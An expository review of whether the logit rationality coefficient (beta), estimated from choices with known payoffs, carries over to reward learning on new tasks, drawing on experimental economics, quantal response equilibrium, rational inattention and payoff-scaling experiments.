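# Whether rationality coefficients estimated on known-payoff tasks transfer to new tasks

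## What it means to calibrate choice noise on tasks with known payoffs

People's choices are a noisy signal of what they want. Someone who prefers tea will sometimes pick coffee because they are rushed, tired or misread a label. Models of choice therefore include a number for how closely choices follow preferences. Researchers who build systems that learn from human choices call it the rationality coefficient, β (beta), and economists call it the precision parameter, λ (lambda). It is hard to measure because an observer who sees an odd choice can't easily tell a mistake from an unusual taste. Experimenters avoid this problem by setting the value of each option themselves, usually by attaching a payment to it, and counting how often people choose the better one. One proposal in machine learning is to measure β this way and then use it on tasks where nobody knows what the options are worth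 to the person choosing.

### The logit choice rule

Nearly all of this work rests on the logit choice rule, which machine-learning researchers call Boltzmann rationality. Under this rule, a person picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × its payoff):

P(A) = exp(β × payoff of A) / [sum of exp(β × payoff) over all the options]

With only two options, the payoffs matter through the gap between them:

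P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff gap))

At β = 0 the payoffs drop out and every option is equally likely. As β grows towards infinity, all the probability moves to the best option. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that a choice then becomes a hard constraint: whatever the person picked must be at least as good as everything they passed over, and the model has no room for a slip. In between, people make mistakes, but they make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. These are the chances of picking the better of two options:

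| β per point | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| 0.69 | 67% | 80% | 98% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| infinity | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under the logit rule, β = 0.69 means that each extra point in the payoff gap doubles the odds of choosing the better option. Anyone who measures β at one gap and uses it at another relies on this strong assumption about behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a different error model, in which people follow the logit rule 90% of the time and answer at random otherwise, so some mistakes remain however wide the gap.

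Kaufmann and colleagues justify the logit rule by assuming that a person perceives each option's value with some random error and chooses the option that looks best. If the errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the logit rule, and β measures how large the payoffs are compared with the errors. Jeon and colleagues derive the same rule for someone who accepts an average reward within some margin of the best and otherwise chooses as randomly as possible. A wider margin gives a lower β. On either account, β could easily depend on the task as well as the person, since some options are harder to judge than others and people take more care over some decisions.

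### Paying people to fix what an option is worth

Counting mistakes requires knowing which option is better for the person choosing. The economist Vernon Smith developed a way to arrange this, called induced value, and published it in *Experimental economics* (Smith, 1976). It relies on nonsatiation, the condition that an autonomous person, given a costless choice between two alternatives that differ only in how much money they pay, always takes the one that pays more. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, restates this condition and gives the example of buyers in a laboratory market for a commodity that has no use. The experimenter gives each buyer a schedule of the cash they will receive for each unit they acquire. Any buyer who prefers more money to less does best to keep buying until the cash value of the next unit falls to its price.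 The experimenter therefore knows the demand curve from the schedules.

Smith acknowledged that his argument depends on the words "costless" and "autonomous". Thinking takes effort, so a participant's net gain from a choice is the money minus the effort of working out the answer, which nobody observes. Smith called this a "principle of indeterminacy", since payment sets an option's gross value but leaves its net value unknown. Participants may also enjoy winning for its own sake, which does little harm to the experiment. They may also care what other participants earn, which can be a serious problem. Smith suggested that experimenters pay a small commission on each trade, make the rewards large relative to the difficulty of the task, and tell participants only their own payoffs.

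By 1982 Smith had turned these ideas into a longer list. Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of course slides, gives the five conditions as:

- nonsatiation
- saliency: rewards depend on what participants do, in a way they understand (a flat fee for showing up fails this)
- dominance: the rewards outweigh the effort and any other private costs
- privacy: participants see only their own payoffs
- parallelism: what holds in the laboratory holds outside it

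Failures of dominance affect β most directly. If reading two options carefully takes more effort than 2 points are worth to a participant, guessing is sensible, yet the experimenter will record a low β. Nonsatiation guarantees only that people prefer more money to less, but the logit rule uses the size of the difference in value. Treating points as payoffs therefore also assumes that value rises in proportion to points, which seems a fair approximation for the few dollars at stake in most experiments.

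Parallelism is the economists' looser version of the transfer question. Smith was thinking of propositions such as "prices in this kind of market settle near the competitive level", and he thought only evidence could establish how well they hold across environments. Using the same β on a new task requires its value to stay roughly constant, and a qualitative pattern can hold across settings much more easily than a number can.

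### Estimating β when the payoffs are known

Suppose a participant makes 100 choices between two options, one worth 2 points more than the other, and takes the better one 80 times. For any candidate β the logit rule gives the probability of a good choice, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β)). The logarithm of the probability of the whole record is, up to a constant,

80 × ln(p) + 20 × ln(1 − p)

Maximum-likelihood estimation chooses the β that makes the observed choices most probable. The likelihood peaks where p, the probability of a good choice, equals the observed share, 0.8. The odds of a good choice are then 4 to 1, so exp(2β) = 4 and β = ln(4)/2, about 0.69 per point.

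A hundred choices give only a rough estimate of β. The standard error is 1/√(100 × 2² × 0.8 × 0.2), or 0.125, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.45 to 0.94, a factor of two. The estimate is even less precise when the questions are easy. A participant who gets 95 out of 100 right has an estimated β of 1.47, and one who gets 99 right has 2.30, so four more correct answers raise the estimate by more than half. With a perfect score, the likelihood keeps rising with β, so there is no finite estimate. A useful calibration task has to be hard enough that people sometimes get it wrong.

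By the same calculation, when the options vary from question to question, the best-fitting β is the one at which the total payoff the rule predicts equals the total payoff the participant earned. In the example, counting the worse option as zero, the participant earned 160 of a possible 200 points, and at β = 0.69 the rule predicts 160. On a given set of questions, β therefore reflects only how much of the available payoff the participant failed to earn, not why. Someone whose finger slips at random and someone who consistently misjudges one kind of option can have the same β, and there is little reason to expect their mistakes to match on the next task.

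Much of the evidence about β comes from games, in which the payoff to an option depends on what the other players do. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, extended the logit rule to games. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every player follows the rule and correctly anticipates the noise in everyone else's play. Let π be the probabilities with which each player uses each strategy, and let uᵢⱼ(π) be player i's expected payoff from strategy j when everyone plays according to π. Then π is a QRE if, for every player and strategy, πᵢⱼ = exp(β × uᵢⱼ(π)) / Σₖ exp(β × uᵢₖ(π)). Because π appears on both sides, a QRE is a fixed point. At β = 0 everyone plays at random, and as β goes to infinity, QRE approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for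 Social Science*, describe QRE as replacing sharp best responses with smoothed ones. Researchers estimate β by finding the QRE that makes the observed play most likely. A popular shortcut computes each strategy's payoff from the opponents' observed behaviour, then fits the logit rule as if each player faced an ordinary decision. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, find that the two methods give systematically different results on the same data, so a reported β depends partly on the estimation method.

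### Why reward learning wants the number

In the laboratory, researchers know the payoffs and estimate β. In reward learning, a system instead has to infer the reward function, the rule that assigns a value to each outcome, from people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers fit a reward model to people's judgements of a system's behaviour and then train the system to score well on that model. Jeon and colleagues showed that the logit rule can describe many types of feedback, including comparisons, demonstrations and switching a robot off. Each is a choice from a set of options, and the learner uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the reward.

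In that update, β sets how strongly each choice changes the learner's beliefs. Suppose a learner considers two reward functions equally likely, one on which A beats B by 2 points and one on which B beats A by 2, and then sees a person choose A once. It becomes 55% confident in the first function if β = 0.1, 80% confident if β = 0.69, and 98% confident if β = 2. If the person is careless, 98% is too confident, because the choice may have been a slip.

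Choices alone usually can't determine β. A person who picks A over B 80% of the time might value A 2 points more than B with β at 0.69, or 0.69 points more with β at 2, and the choices would look the same. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) gives the general form of this result and a method that avoids the problem by requiring the reward weights to sum to one. Sufficiently varied choices then determine β without known payoffs, but on a scale the researchers chose by convention.

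Most developers have assumed a value for the rationality coefficient β rather than measuring it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) notes that earlier work either left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it at some heuristic value for every feedback type. This is still common. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the proof that the standard model for pairwise comparisons is a special case of a broader family requires a noise scale of one. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods for learning rewards from demonstrations require the designer to specify β. With little data, the learner in its simulations did best when it assumed a noisier demonstrator than the real one. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF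 by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead varies β from one comparison to the next, according to how reliable the feedback is likely to be.

A default of β = 1 can be harmless. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) uses simulated people with β = 20 and a learner that assumes β = 1. When two options differ in reward by 0.1, a simulated person picks the better one 88% of the time, and the learner can account for this only by inferring a difference of 2. The inferred rewards are all twenty times too large but in the right order, so a system that only has to pick the best option still can. The wrong scale causes problems for a learner that combines demonstrations with comparisons, because it has to weight each by its reliability, and for one that weighs a person's preferences against a cost in money, because it has to express both in the same unit. It also causes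 problems for a learner that considers only rewards of a limited size, because it can't scale them up to compensate.

For cases like these, Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that estimating β requires a calibration reward function, one that the person pursues and the researchers already know. In the same survey, they judge this kind of calibration "not feasible for most tasks". For example, researchers can't tell a person how much to like a poem and then treat the resulting choices as that person's own taste. An obvious response is to calibrate on tasks where it is feasible and use the result on tasks where it isn't.

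The proposal is to calibrate by estimating β from choices with known payoffs, then hold that β fixed while inferring unknown rewards from people's choices on the target task. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) includes a version of this in an appendix, estimating each person's β from choices that involve known payments. Its error analysis shows that a given percentage error in β, measured against the estimate, produces the same percentage error in every inferred difference in value.

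Suppose the participant with β = 0.69 prefers one style of written summary to another in 90 of 100 comparisons on the target task. The inferred gap is ln(9)/0.69, about 3.2 points. But judging summaries is harder than comparing two numbers on a screen. If the person's β on summaries is only half as large, the true gap is about 6.3 points. A system using the inferred gap will still pick the better style, but it will wrongly reject that style if choosing it means giving up 5 points elsewhere. Whether β transfers therefore depends on how much its value changes between the calibration task and the target task, and on how large an error the intended use can tolerate.

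## What theory says must hold for the coefficient to carry over

β measures how strongly choices respond to each unit of payoff, so a value such as 0.69 is incomplete without its unit. The participant who took the better of two options 80% of the time, when the options differed by 2 points, has β = 0.69 per point. If a point is worth 5 cents, the same choices give a β of about 14 per dollar. Using 0.69 in a task that pays in dollars, without converting it, would make β too small by a factor of twenty.

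Bland and Turocy give the general rule for games. Take a game with payoffs u, and a second game with the same strategies and payoffs u′ = Ku + L, where K is positive. Suppose play in the second game is a QRE at some value β′. Then the odds between any two strategies j and k of one player are

πⱼ / πₖ = exp[β′ × (u′ⱼ − u′ₖ)] = exp[Kβ′ × (uⱼ − uₖ)]

The constant L cancels in the subtraction, leaving the QRE condition for the first game with β = Kβ′, so the same play is an equilibrium of both games. If people make identical choices in the two games, the β fitted to the game with K times the payoffs is 1/K of the β fitted to the other game.

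When K comes only from recording payoffs in cents instead of dollars, people's choices can't change and the conversion is exact. But people who are actually paid K times as much may choose differently, and the proof gives only the β a researcher would estimate if their choices stayed the same.

From choices on the target task, we can infer only the product of β and the reward gap, so an 80% preference for one option implies a gap of 2 points if β is 0.69 and 8 points if β is 0.17. More comparisons of the same two options give a more precise estimate of the product, but they don't separate β from the gap.

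On a task such as choosing between two styles of summary, a "point" also needs a definition, and the most natural one is a rate of exchange. If a person who prefers style A becomes indifferent when style B comes with a 3-point bonus, the gap is 3 points. Under the logit rule, the bonus at which the person chooses each style equally often is the same whatever β is, so this method measures the gap without calibration. For β to transfer to a task that pays no points, the gap inferred from choices made without a bonus, using the calibrated β, should match the gap measured with the bonus.

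### When a wrong β does no harm

As the simulated people with β = 20 showed, a wrong β can rescale the inferred rewards without changing their order. This also holds in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's decisions over many steps. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that a learner using the Boltzmann model tolerates any error in β but none in the discount parameter, which sets how much less a reward counts when it comes later. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that none of the standard models are robust to a wrong discount parameter or wrong assumptions about how actions change the world. A model in which people always choose optimally, the limit of infinite β, isn't robust to any misspecification.

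Knowing β exactly settles only the scale of the reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, even with β given, Boltzmann-rational behaviour determines the reward function only up to two kinds of change. Potential shaping adds bonuses that cancel out over time, and the other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same. Neither affects which course of action is better.

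### When the scale matters

These results assume one person, one feedback type and a learner with no prior expectations about the size of rewards. With such expectations, a wrong β can reverse the ranking. Suppose the learner starts with a bell curve for the reward gap between each style and a plain reference text, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. A person then chooses style X over the reference in 8 of 10 comparisons and style Y in 70 of 100.

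| β the learner assumes | Most probable gap for X | Most probable gap for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 1.5 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.17 | 1.6 points | 3.5 points |

At the lower β, each choice is weak evidence. Ten choices move the learner's estimate only a fifth of the way from zero to the 8 points they would otherwise imply, while a hundred choices move it most of the way to 4.9. So from the same data, the learner ranks X higher at one value of β and Y higher at the other.

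A hard limit on rewards has a similar effect. If a learner assumes β = 0.17 and is given only comparisons with A, it may need a reward gap of 8 points to explain the choices between A and B, and 16 for those between A and C. If it allows no gap above 5 points, it sets both to 5 and rates B and C as equally good.

Combining choices from several people raises a different problem, because a Bayesian learner weights each choice by the β of the person who made it. Suppose A is either 2 points better than B or 2 points worse, with equal prior probability. A careful person with β = 2 picks A, and two others with β = 0.69 each pick B. The learner should conclude that A is better, with 77% confidence. If it assumes the same β for everyone, it follows the majority and concludes that B is better. The same arithmetic applies when a learner combines comparisons with demonstrations.

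For this use, though, only the ratios between the βs matter. If calibration makes all three people look twice as precise as they are, the learner still gives the careful person's judgments the most weight, but its conclusions are overconfident. A calibration task can therefore be useful for weighting people even when its absolute estimates don't transfer, provided they're off by roughly the same factor for everyone.

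The learner's confidence and its choice of what to ask next do depend on the actual size of β. When two options are nearly tied, a hundred answers give an estimate of the gap between them with a standard error of 0.29 points if β = 0.69 and 1.15 points if β = 0.17. If the target is 0.29 points, a learner that assumes β = 0.69 when the true value is 0.17 will stop after 100 questions when it needs 1,600.

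### What happens to β when the stakes rise

Whether one β can describe both a task with small payoffs and a task with large ones depends on where the noise comes from. Suppose an experimenter quadruples every payoff in the calibration task, so that the 2-point gap becomes 8. The participant chose correctly 80% of the time before the change. Different accounts of noise make these predictions for afterwards:

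| Source of the noise | Correct choices at 8 points | β fitted at 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of a fixed size in points | 99.6% | 0.69 |
| Errors in proportion to the payoffs | 80% | 0.17 |
| Errors in beliefs | 80% | 0.17 |
| Information bought at a constant price | 99.6% | 0.69 |
| Information bought at a rising price | 92% | 0.31 |
| A fixed capacity for information | 80% | 0.17 |
| Precision bought at a constant price | 99% | 0.57 |

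If a person misjudges each option by an amount unrelated to the payoffs, the logit rule predicts that β stays at 0.69 when the gap between the options grows from 2 points to 8. The chance of a correct choice rises to 1/(1 + exp(−0.69 × 8)), because errors that often hid a 2-point gap rarely hide an 8-point one.

If errors grow in proportion to the payoffs, quadrupling the payoffs leaves accuracy at 80% and cuts β to a quarter of its old value. This is the worst case for reward learning, because the person picks the better option 80% of the time whether the gap is 2 points, 8 or 800. Their choices therefore contain no information about the size of the reward, and no calibration can recover it.

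**Errors in beliefs.** Proportional errors arise naturally when people misjudge the odds and then act sensibly on what they believe. In *Stochastic Equilibria*, Friedman (2022) builds a model of games on this idea, called noisy belief equilibrium. Each player draws a random belief about how likely the opponent is to take each action, then makes the best choice given that belief. The beliefs are as likely to be too high as too low, and they shift in the same direction as the opponent's actual behaviour.

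In one of his examples, a player earns X points for choosing "up" when the opponent chooses "left", 1 point for choosing "down" when the opponent chooses "right", and nothing otherwise. Going up is the better bet whenever the player thinks the chance of "left" exceeds 1/(1 + X). Multiplying all the player's payoffs by four leaves that threshold the same, so the same spread of beliefs produces the same mix of choices. This is also true of individual decisions. Someone choosing between a sure 4 points and a gamble for 10 should gamble if the chance of winning is above 40%, and the threshold is still 40% when the payoffs are 16 and 40.

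Friedman also proves that models with noise in the choice itself can't easily reproduce this. Under a rule that depends only on payoff differences, like the logit, going from payoffs of 3 and 1 to payoffs of 12 and 4 has the same effect as raising the 3 to 9 and leaving the 1 unchanged, because both make the difference 8. If such a rule were unaffected by the stakes, it would have to be unaffected by the payoffs as well. A rule based on payoff ratios, such as one that chooses each option in proportion to a power of its payoff, is unaffected by the stakes, but adding the same bonus to every option changes the choices it predicts. If such a rule predicts that people choose the better option 80% of the time at payoffs of 3 and 1, it also predicts 80% at 12 and 4, but only 55% at 13 and 11, where each of the original payoffs has increased by 10 points.

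A calibration task with a single set of payoffs can't distinguish errors in beliefs from errors in choice. Friedman shows that in any one generalized matching pennies game, where one player gains when their choices match and the other gains when they differ, both kinds of noise allow the same set of behaviour. Their effects on behaviour differ when the payoffs change.

They also differ when one option is plainly worse. A player with noisy beliefs never picks an option that is worse whatever the opponent does, since no belief could justify it. On this account, someone choosing between two sure payments should never err, because they have no uncertain outcome to misjudge. Friedman adds a small chance of random slips to the model to account for the mistakes people do make. A β measured on such a task would reflect only those slips and would be of little use for a target task where the difficulty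 is judging how things will turn out.

**Information bought with effort.** The remaining accounts treat noise as a decision. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, assume that a person doesn't know the payoffs at the start and can find out more at a cost proportional to the uncertainty removed. With two options the model is short enough to solve here. Let each option be equally likely to be the better one, by g points, and let p be the chance that the person ends up choosing correctly. Before looking into it, the person's uncertainty, measured as entropy, is ln(2). Afterwards it is h(p) = −p ln(p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). If removing one unit of uncertainty costs κ points, the person chooses p to maximise

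g × p − κ × [ln(2) − h(p)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives g = κ × ln[p/(1 − p)], and solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/κ))

This is the logit rule with β = 1/κ. Matějka and McKay prove the same for any number of options that look alike beforehand.

People in this model try harder when more is at stake. At a gap of 2 points the person gathers 0.28 bits of information, and at 8 points 0.96 bits. One bit would be enough to answer the question with certainty. β stays at 0.69 because each bit still takes the same effort, and a constant β already predicts the higher accuracy that the extra effort produces.

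The cost per bit needn't be constant, however. Matějka and McKay point out that, with a more general cost function, the marginal cost (the cost of the last bit acquired) replaces κ. If each extra bit costs more than the one before, β falls as the stakes rise. The 92% in the table comes from a cost that grows with the square of the information acquired. In the extreme case, a person has a fixed capacity of, say, 0.28 bits per question, and accuracy stays at 80% at any stakes, just as with proportional errors.

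Apart from stakes, β depends on κ, the effort needed to learn about a particular kind of thing. If judging summaries takes more effort than comparing two numbers, the same person, paid the same, will have a lower β on summaries. The model gives no reason to expect transfer unless the two tasks are about equally hard to think through.

Prior beliefs also matter. If one option seems more promising at the start, choices favour it, and the person picks each option with probability proportional to its prior weight times exp(β × its payoff). Suppose someone who would choose a familiar brand nine times in ten before looking into it has β = 0.69. A learner that fits the plain logit rule will overestimate the brand's payoff by ln(9)/0.69, or about 3.2 points. A calibration task with unlabelled options would not reveal this error.

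*Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that the logit choice rule follows from measuring information by entropy, and that other measures lead to other choice rules. Under those rules, there may be no single β to carry over.

In *Endogenous quantal response equilibrium* (Friedman, 2020), each player first chooses a β, weighing the effort a higher β takes against the better decisions it brings, and then plays according to the logit rule. Gressani (2015), in *Endogeneous quantal response equilibrium for normal form games*, had earlier proposed a similar trade-off. The standard model with a fixed β is a limiting case of Friedman's. Players would have a fixed β if raising it took negligible effort up to some level and prohibitive effort beyond it.

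With two options g points apart, a person with precision β earns g × p on average, counting the worse option as zero, where p is the logit probability of choosing correctly. Raising β slightly increases these earnings at a rate of g² × p × (1 − p). The person keeps adding precision until this rate falls to the price of a further unit of β. For the participant with a 2-point gap and 80% accuracy, the rate is 4 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.64 points per unit of β, so suppose that is the price. The best β at other gaps is then:

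| Gap | Best β | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0 | 50% |
| 2 points | 0.69 | 80% |
| 3 points | 0.83 | 92% |
| 8 points | 0.57 | 99% |
| 20 points | 0.32 | 99.8% |

When the gap is below 1.6 points, paying attention takes more effort than it is worth, so the person guesses. Above that, β rises to a peak at a gap of about 3 points and then declines, because a large difference is easy to see without much attention. The exact figures depend on how much effort attention is assumed to take, but a calibration task with tiny rewards could produce a β of zero for someone who is quite precise when the rewards are larger, and a β measured at a gap of 3 points would be too high for a gap of 20.

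The two effort models differ only in what they treat as requiring effort, but one keeps β constant and the other makes it rise and then fall. So we can't tell whether people's β changes, or in which direction, just from knowing that they concentrate more when the stakes are high.

### When the game itself limits β

In the accounts so far, β depends on the person, the payoffs or the difficulty of the task. In *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, Compte (2025) argues that it depends on the game. He starts from the idea that experience should reduce errors, since a player who sees the same situation repeatedly learns what each option is worth. In a game, however, the situation consists of other players who are learning too.

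Compte models this with a thought experiment. Everyone starts at β = 0, choosing at random. Then β rises by a small step, and players repeatedly respond to each other's current behaviour using the logit rule. If play settles down, people have a stable situation to learn from, and β can rise again. If play starts to cycle, learning stops. The last β at which play still settles is the barrier to learning.

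In matching pennies with a 1-point prize, both players choose heads half the time at equilibrium. If one player's probability of choosing heads shifts slightly, the logit rule shifts the other's by β/2 times as much. These disturbances die out when β is below 2 per point and grow when it is above 2. With a 4-point prize, the threshold is 0.5 per point.

Compte proves more generally that multiplying all payoffs by a constant changes the barrier but not the predicted play. His account therefore agrees with proportional noise that scaling the stakes doesn't change predicted play, though for an unrelated reason. But it is incompatible with a common β across games. He expects experienced players to reach Nash equilibrium in games that are stable at every β, and to keep making errors in games where the barrier is low. His predictions fit published data on several well-known games, although for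 one variant he had to assume that some players don't think strategically at all.

An ordinary decision involves no opponent who reacts, so play settles at every β, and by Compte's logic practice should eventually remove the errors. He allows for other sources of noise, such as calculation mistakes, which might well remain. But a β estimated from a game could partly measure how hard the opponents are to predict, and that difficulty is absent when the same person compares two summaries alone.

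### Why a good fit in one task is weak evidence

*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) shows that data from a single game do little to rule out any of these accounts. In the general form of QRE, each player adds a random error, averaging zero, to the payoff of every option and picks the option with the highest total. The logit rule requires these errors to be independent draws from one Gumbel distribution. If the errors for different options can instead have different distributions, or have the same distribution but be correlated, QRE can match any pattern of behaviour in any one game exactly, provided players use every option at least occasionally.

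Two options are enough to illustrate their construction. Suppose option 2 is worth 2 points more than option 1, but people choose option 1 80% of the time. Assume they judge option 2 correctly, but overrate option 1 by 3 points on 80% of occasions and underrate it by 12 points on the other 20%. These errors average zero, since 0.8 × 3 = 0.2 × 12, and they lead people to pick the worse option exactly as often as observed. The model therefore fits behaviour that looks like a plain preference for the worse option.

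Friedman objects in *Stochastic Equilibria* that this has limited practical relevance because most researchers use the logit rule, which is much less flexible. The objection is fair for games with many options, where a single β has to account for several choice frequencies, but it is weaker for a simple calibration task. With two options and one payoff gap, the logit rule can match any accuracy from 50% upwards by adjusting β, so a perfect fit is guaranteed and is no evidence that the rule is right.

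Haile and colleagues also conclude that if known payoffs place no limit on behaviour, then nothing can be learned about unknown payoffs from behaviour in a single game. They add that this hardly matters in the laboratory, where the experimenter sets the payoffs. In reward learning, however, the payoffs on the target task are normally unknown. An 80% preference for option 1 could mean that it is 2 points better or, with the errors just described, 2 points worse.

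An assumption about how errors behave when payoffs change rescues the model. Haile and colleagues call the simplest version invariance, meaning that the distribution of errors is the same whatever the payoffs are. This is a strong form of the transfer claim because it requires the whole distribution to stay the same, while a user of β needs only the logit rule to hold with the same β. It is also narrower, because it covers a change of payoffs among the same options, and moving from numbers on a screen to written summaries changes the options too. Haile and colleagues consider invariance a strong assumption, particularly for anyone who thinks the size of the errors depends on the stakes. They also note that researchers who fit the logit model to several versions of a game typically estimate a new β for each, which avoids testing the assumption.

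Invariance has testable consequences even without the logit rule. Suppose three options pay 6, 4 and 2 points, and the experimenter changes the payoffs to 6, 8 and 4. The middle option gains 4 points, the last gains 2 and the first stays the same. If the errors are invariant, people must choose the middle option at least as often as before, and the middle and last options combined at least as often. In a game, the researcher would apply the same test to expected payoffs, calculated from how the opponents actually played.

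In the special case where every payoff is multiplied by the same factor, invariance requires only that people pick the best option at least as often as they did at the lower stakes, so unchanged accuracy is consistent with it. The logit rule with a fixed β requires much more. When the 2-point gap becomes 8 points, accuracy has to rise from 80% to 99.6%, and a smaller rise means that β has changed.

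## Experiments that change only the size of the payoffs

When an experimenter quadruples every payoff, β should stay the same if people's errors have a fixed size, but fall to a quarter of its original value if the errors grow in proportion to the payoffs. McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999, published in a journal in 2000) designed an experiment around this comparison in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*.

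### The same game at four times the stakes

They ran eight sessions, each with 12 students at the California Institute of Technology, who played 50 rounds of each game they were given. One player, the row player, chose Up or Down. The other, the column player, chose Left or Right. These are the payoffs in units of 10 cents, with the row player's first:

| Choices | Game A | Game B | Game C | Game D |
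|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, Left | 9, 0 | 9, 0 | 36, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Up, Right | 0, 1 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 0, 1 |
| Down, Left | 0, 1 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 0, 1 |
| Down, Right | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 4, 0 | 1, 0 |

Game B is Game A with the column player's payoffs multiplied by 4. Game C multiplies both players' payoffs by 4, so it is Game A at higher stakes. Game D reduces only the row player's largest prize, which makes it a different game. In Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses Up half the time in all four games, and the column player chooses Left 10% of the time in A, B and C and 20% in D.

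For each game, McKelvey and colleagues fitted one β for both roles, choosing the value whose quantal response equilibrium best fits the observed choices. The predictions below come from solving for the equilibrium at each game's own β.

| | Game A | Game B | Game C | Game D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted β, per 10 cents | 5.38 | 0.75 | 1.97 | 7.33 |
| Up, observed | 64% | 63% | 59% | 55% |
| Up, predicted | 69% | 71% | 63% | 59% |
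| Left, observed | 24% | 24% | 26% | 33% |
| Left, predicted | 11% | 22% | 11% | 21% |

β fell from 5.38 in A to 1.97 in C, a factor of 2.7. It would have stayed at 5.38 if errors had stayed the same size, and fallen to 1.35 if errors had grown in proportion to the payoffs. The observed value is between the two, closer to the prediction for proportional errors.

The choices barely changed. With β held at 5.38, the logit rule predicts that quadrupling the stakes will lower the share of Up from 69% to 55%. The observed share fell from 64% to 59%. A constant β implies four such differences between games with different payoff sizes, and McKelvey and colleagues found none of them statistically significant. Play may still have shifted a little, since a sample this size could easily miss a true 5-point change. McKelvey and colleagues also rejected the hypothesis that a single β describes all four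 games.

### What happens when β moves from one game to another

Suppose a researcher had calibrated on Game B and then used β = 0.75 to predict play in Game A. Let p be the probability of Up and q the probability of Left. In Game A, Up earns 9q on average and Down earns 1 − q, so the gap is 10q − 1. Left earns 1 − p and Right earns p, so the gap between them is 1 − 2p. The equilibrium has to satisfy both of these equations:

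p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.75 × (10q − 1)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.75 × (1 − 2p)))

The solution is p = 0.88 and q = 0.36, but the observed shares were 64% and 24%. The actual choices are less probable under these predictions than if everyone had tossed a coin. The transfer also fails in the other direction. With β = 5.38 from Game A, the predicted shares for Game B are 55% Up and 10% Left, but the observed shares were 63% and 24%.

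Game B's β is so low partly because one number has to describe two roles with different incentives. Fitting each role separately, with the shortcut from the first section, gives these approximate values:

| | Game A | Game B | Game C |
|---|---|---|---|
| β for row players, per 10 cents | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| β for column players, per 10 cents | 4 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

When the column players' payoffs in Game B were quadrupled, their β fell almost fourfold, while the row players' payoffs stayed the same and their β barely changed. Both results are close to what we would expect from proportional errors. In Game C the row players' β fell about sevenfold, more than proportional errors can explain, because they chose Up less often even though it now paid four times as much.

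The two roles also differ within a single game. In Game A, Up was worth 14 cents a round more than Down to the row players, and they chose it 64% of the time. Right was worth only 3 cents a round more than Left to the column players, but they chose it 76% of the time. Under the logit rule with one β, the row players should have chosen their better option more often than the column players did, because they had more at stake. One possible reason they didn't is that Up won only about a quarter of the time, so a row player who disliked losing often would have looked careless in a model based only on average earnings.

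### Letting β differ between people

McKelvey and colleagues considered another explanation, that people differ in how precise they are, so a single β fitted to a group can change even when no individual's does. Suppose half the participants always choose the better option and half guess. Together they choose correctly 75% of the time whatever the payoff gap, so the group's fitted β falls to a quarter of its value when the stakes quadruple.

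They therefore extended QRE so that each player has their own β, and estimated how β is distributed in the population. The extended model fits significantly better in every game, but it did not give a value of β that a researcher could use in another game. If differences between people explained why β seemed to change, the typical β should have been similar across games. Instead, it ranged from 1.12 to 11.02, a tenfold range just as wide as the simpler model's 0.75 to 7.33. Much of the range comes from Game D and from the unequal stakes in Game B, so it overstates the effect of payoff size alone.

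### Doubling the prize in larger games

An older view in economics is that people make better decisions when they are paid more. Smith and Walker (1993), in *Monetary Rewards and Decision Cost in Experimental Economics*, proposed that people weigh the effort of deciding well against the money they would gain. Their survey covered about thirty experiments, and they reported that in most of them higher rewards narrowed the spread of choices around the predicted choice.

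Mookherjee and Sopher (1997), in *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games*, tested this idea with master's students at the Delhi School of Economics. In each round one player won a fixed prize of either 5 or 10 rupees, depending on the treatment, and the other got nothing. Players earned about 150 rupees on average, a quarter of a month's room and board in a student dormitory. Each prize was used in two games, one with four actions per player and one with six. Twenty students played each combination of prize and game, in fixed pairs, for 40 rounds.

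Every game included one action that was never better than another available action and sometimes worse. If people make fewer careless mistakes for more money, they should have chosen it less often at 10 rupees. They chose it more often in all four comparisons:

| Player and game | Prize of 5 rupees | Prize of 10 rupees |
|---|---|---|
| Row player, four actions | 6.75% | 9.75% |
| Column player, four actions | 3.25% | 4.75% |
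| Row player, six actions | 3.00% | 4.50% |
| Column player, six actions | 0.75% | 3.00% |

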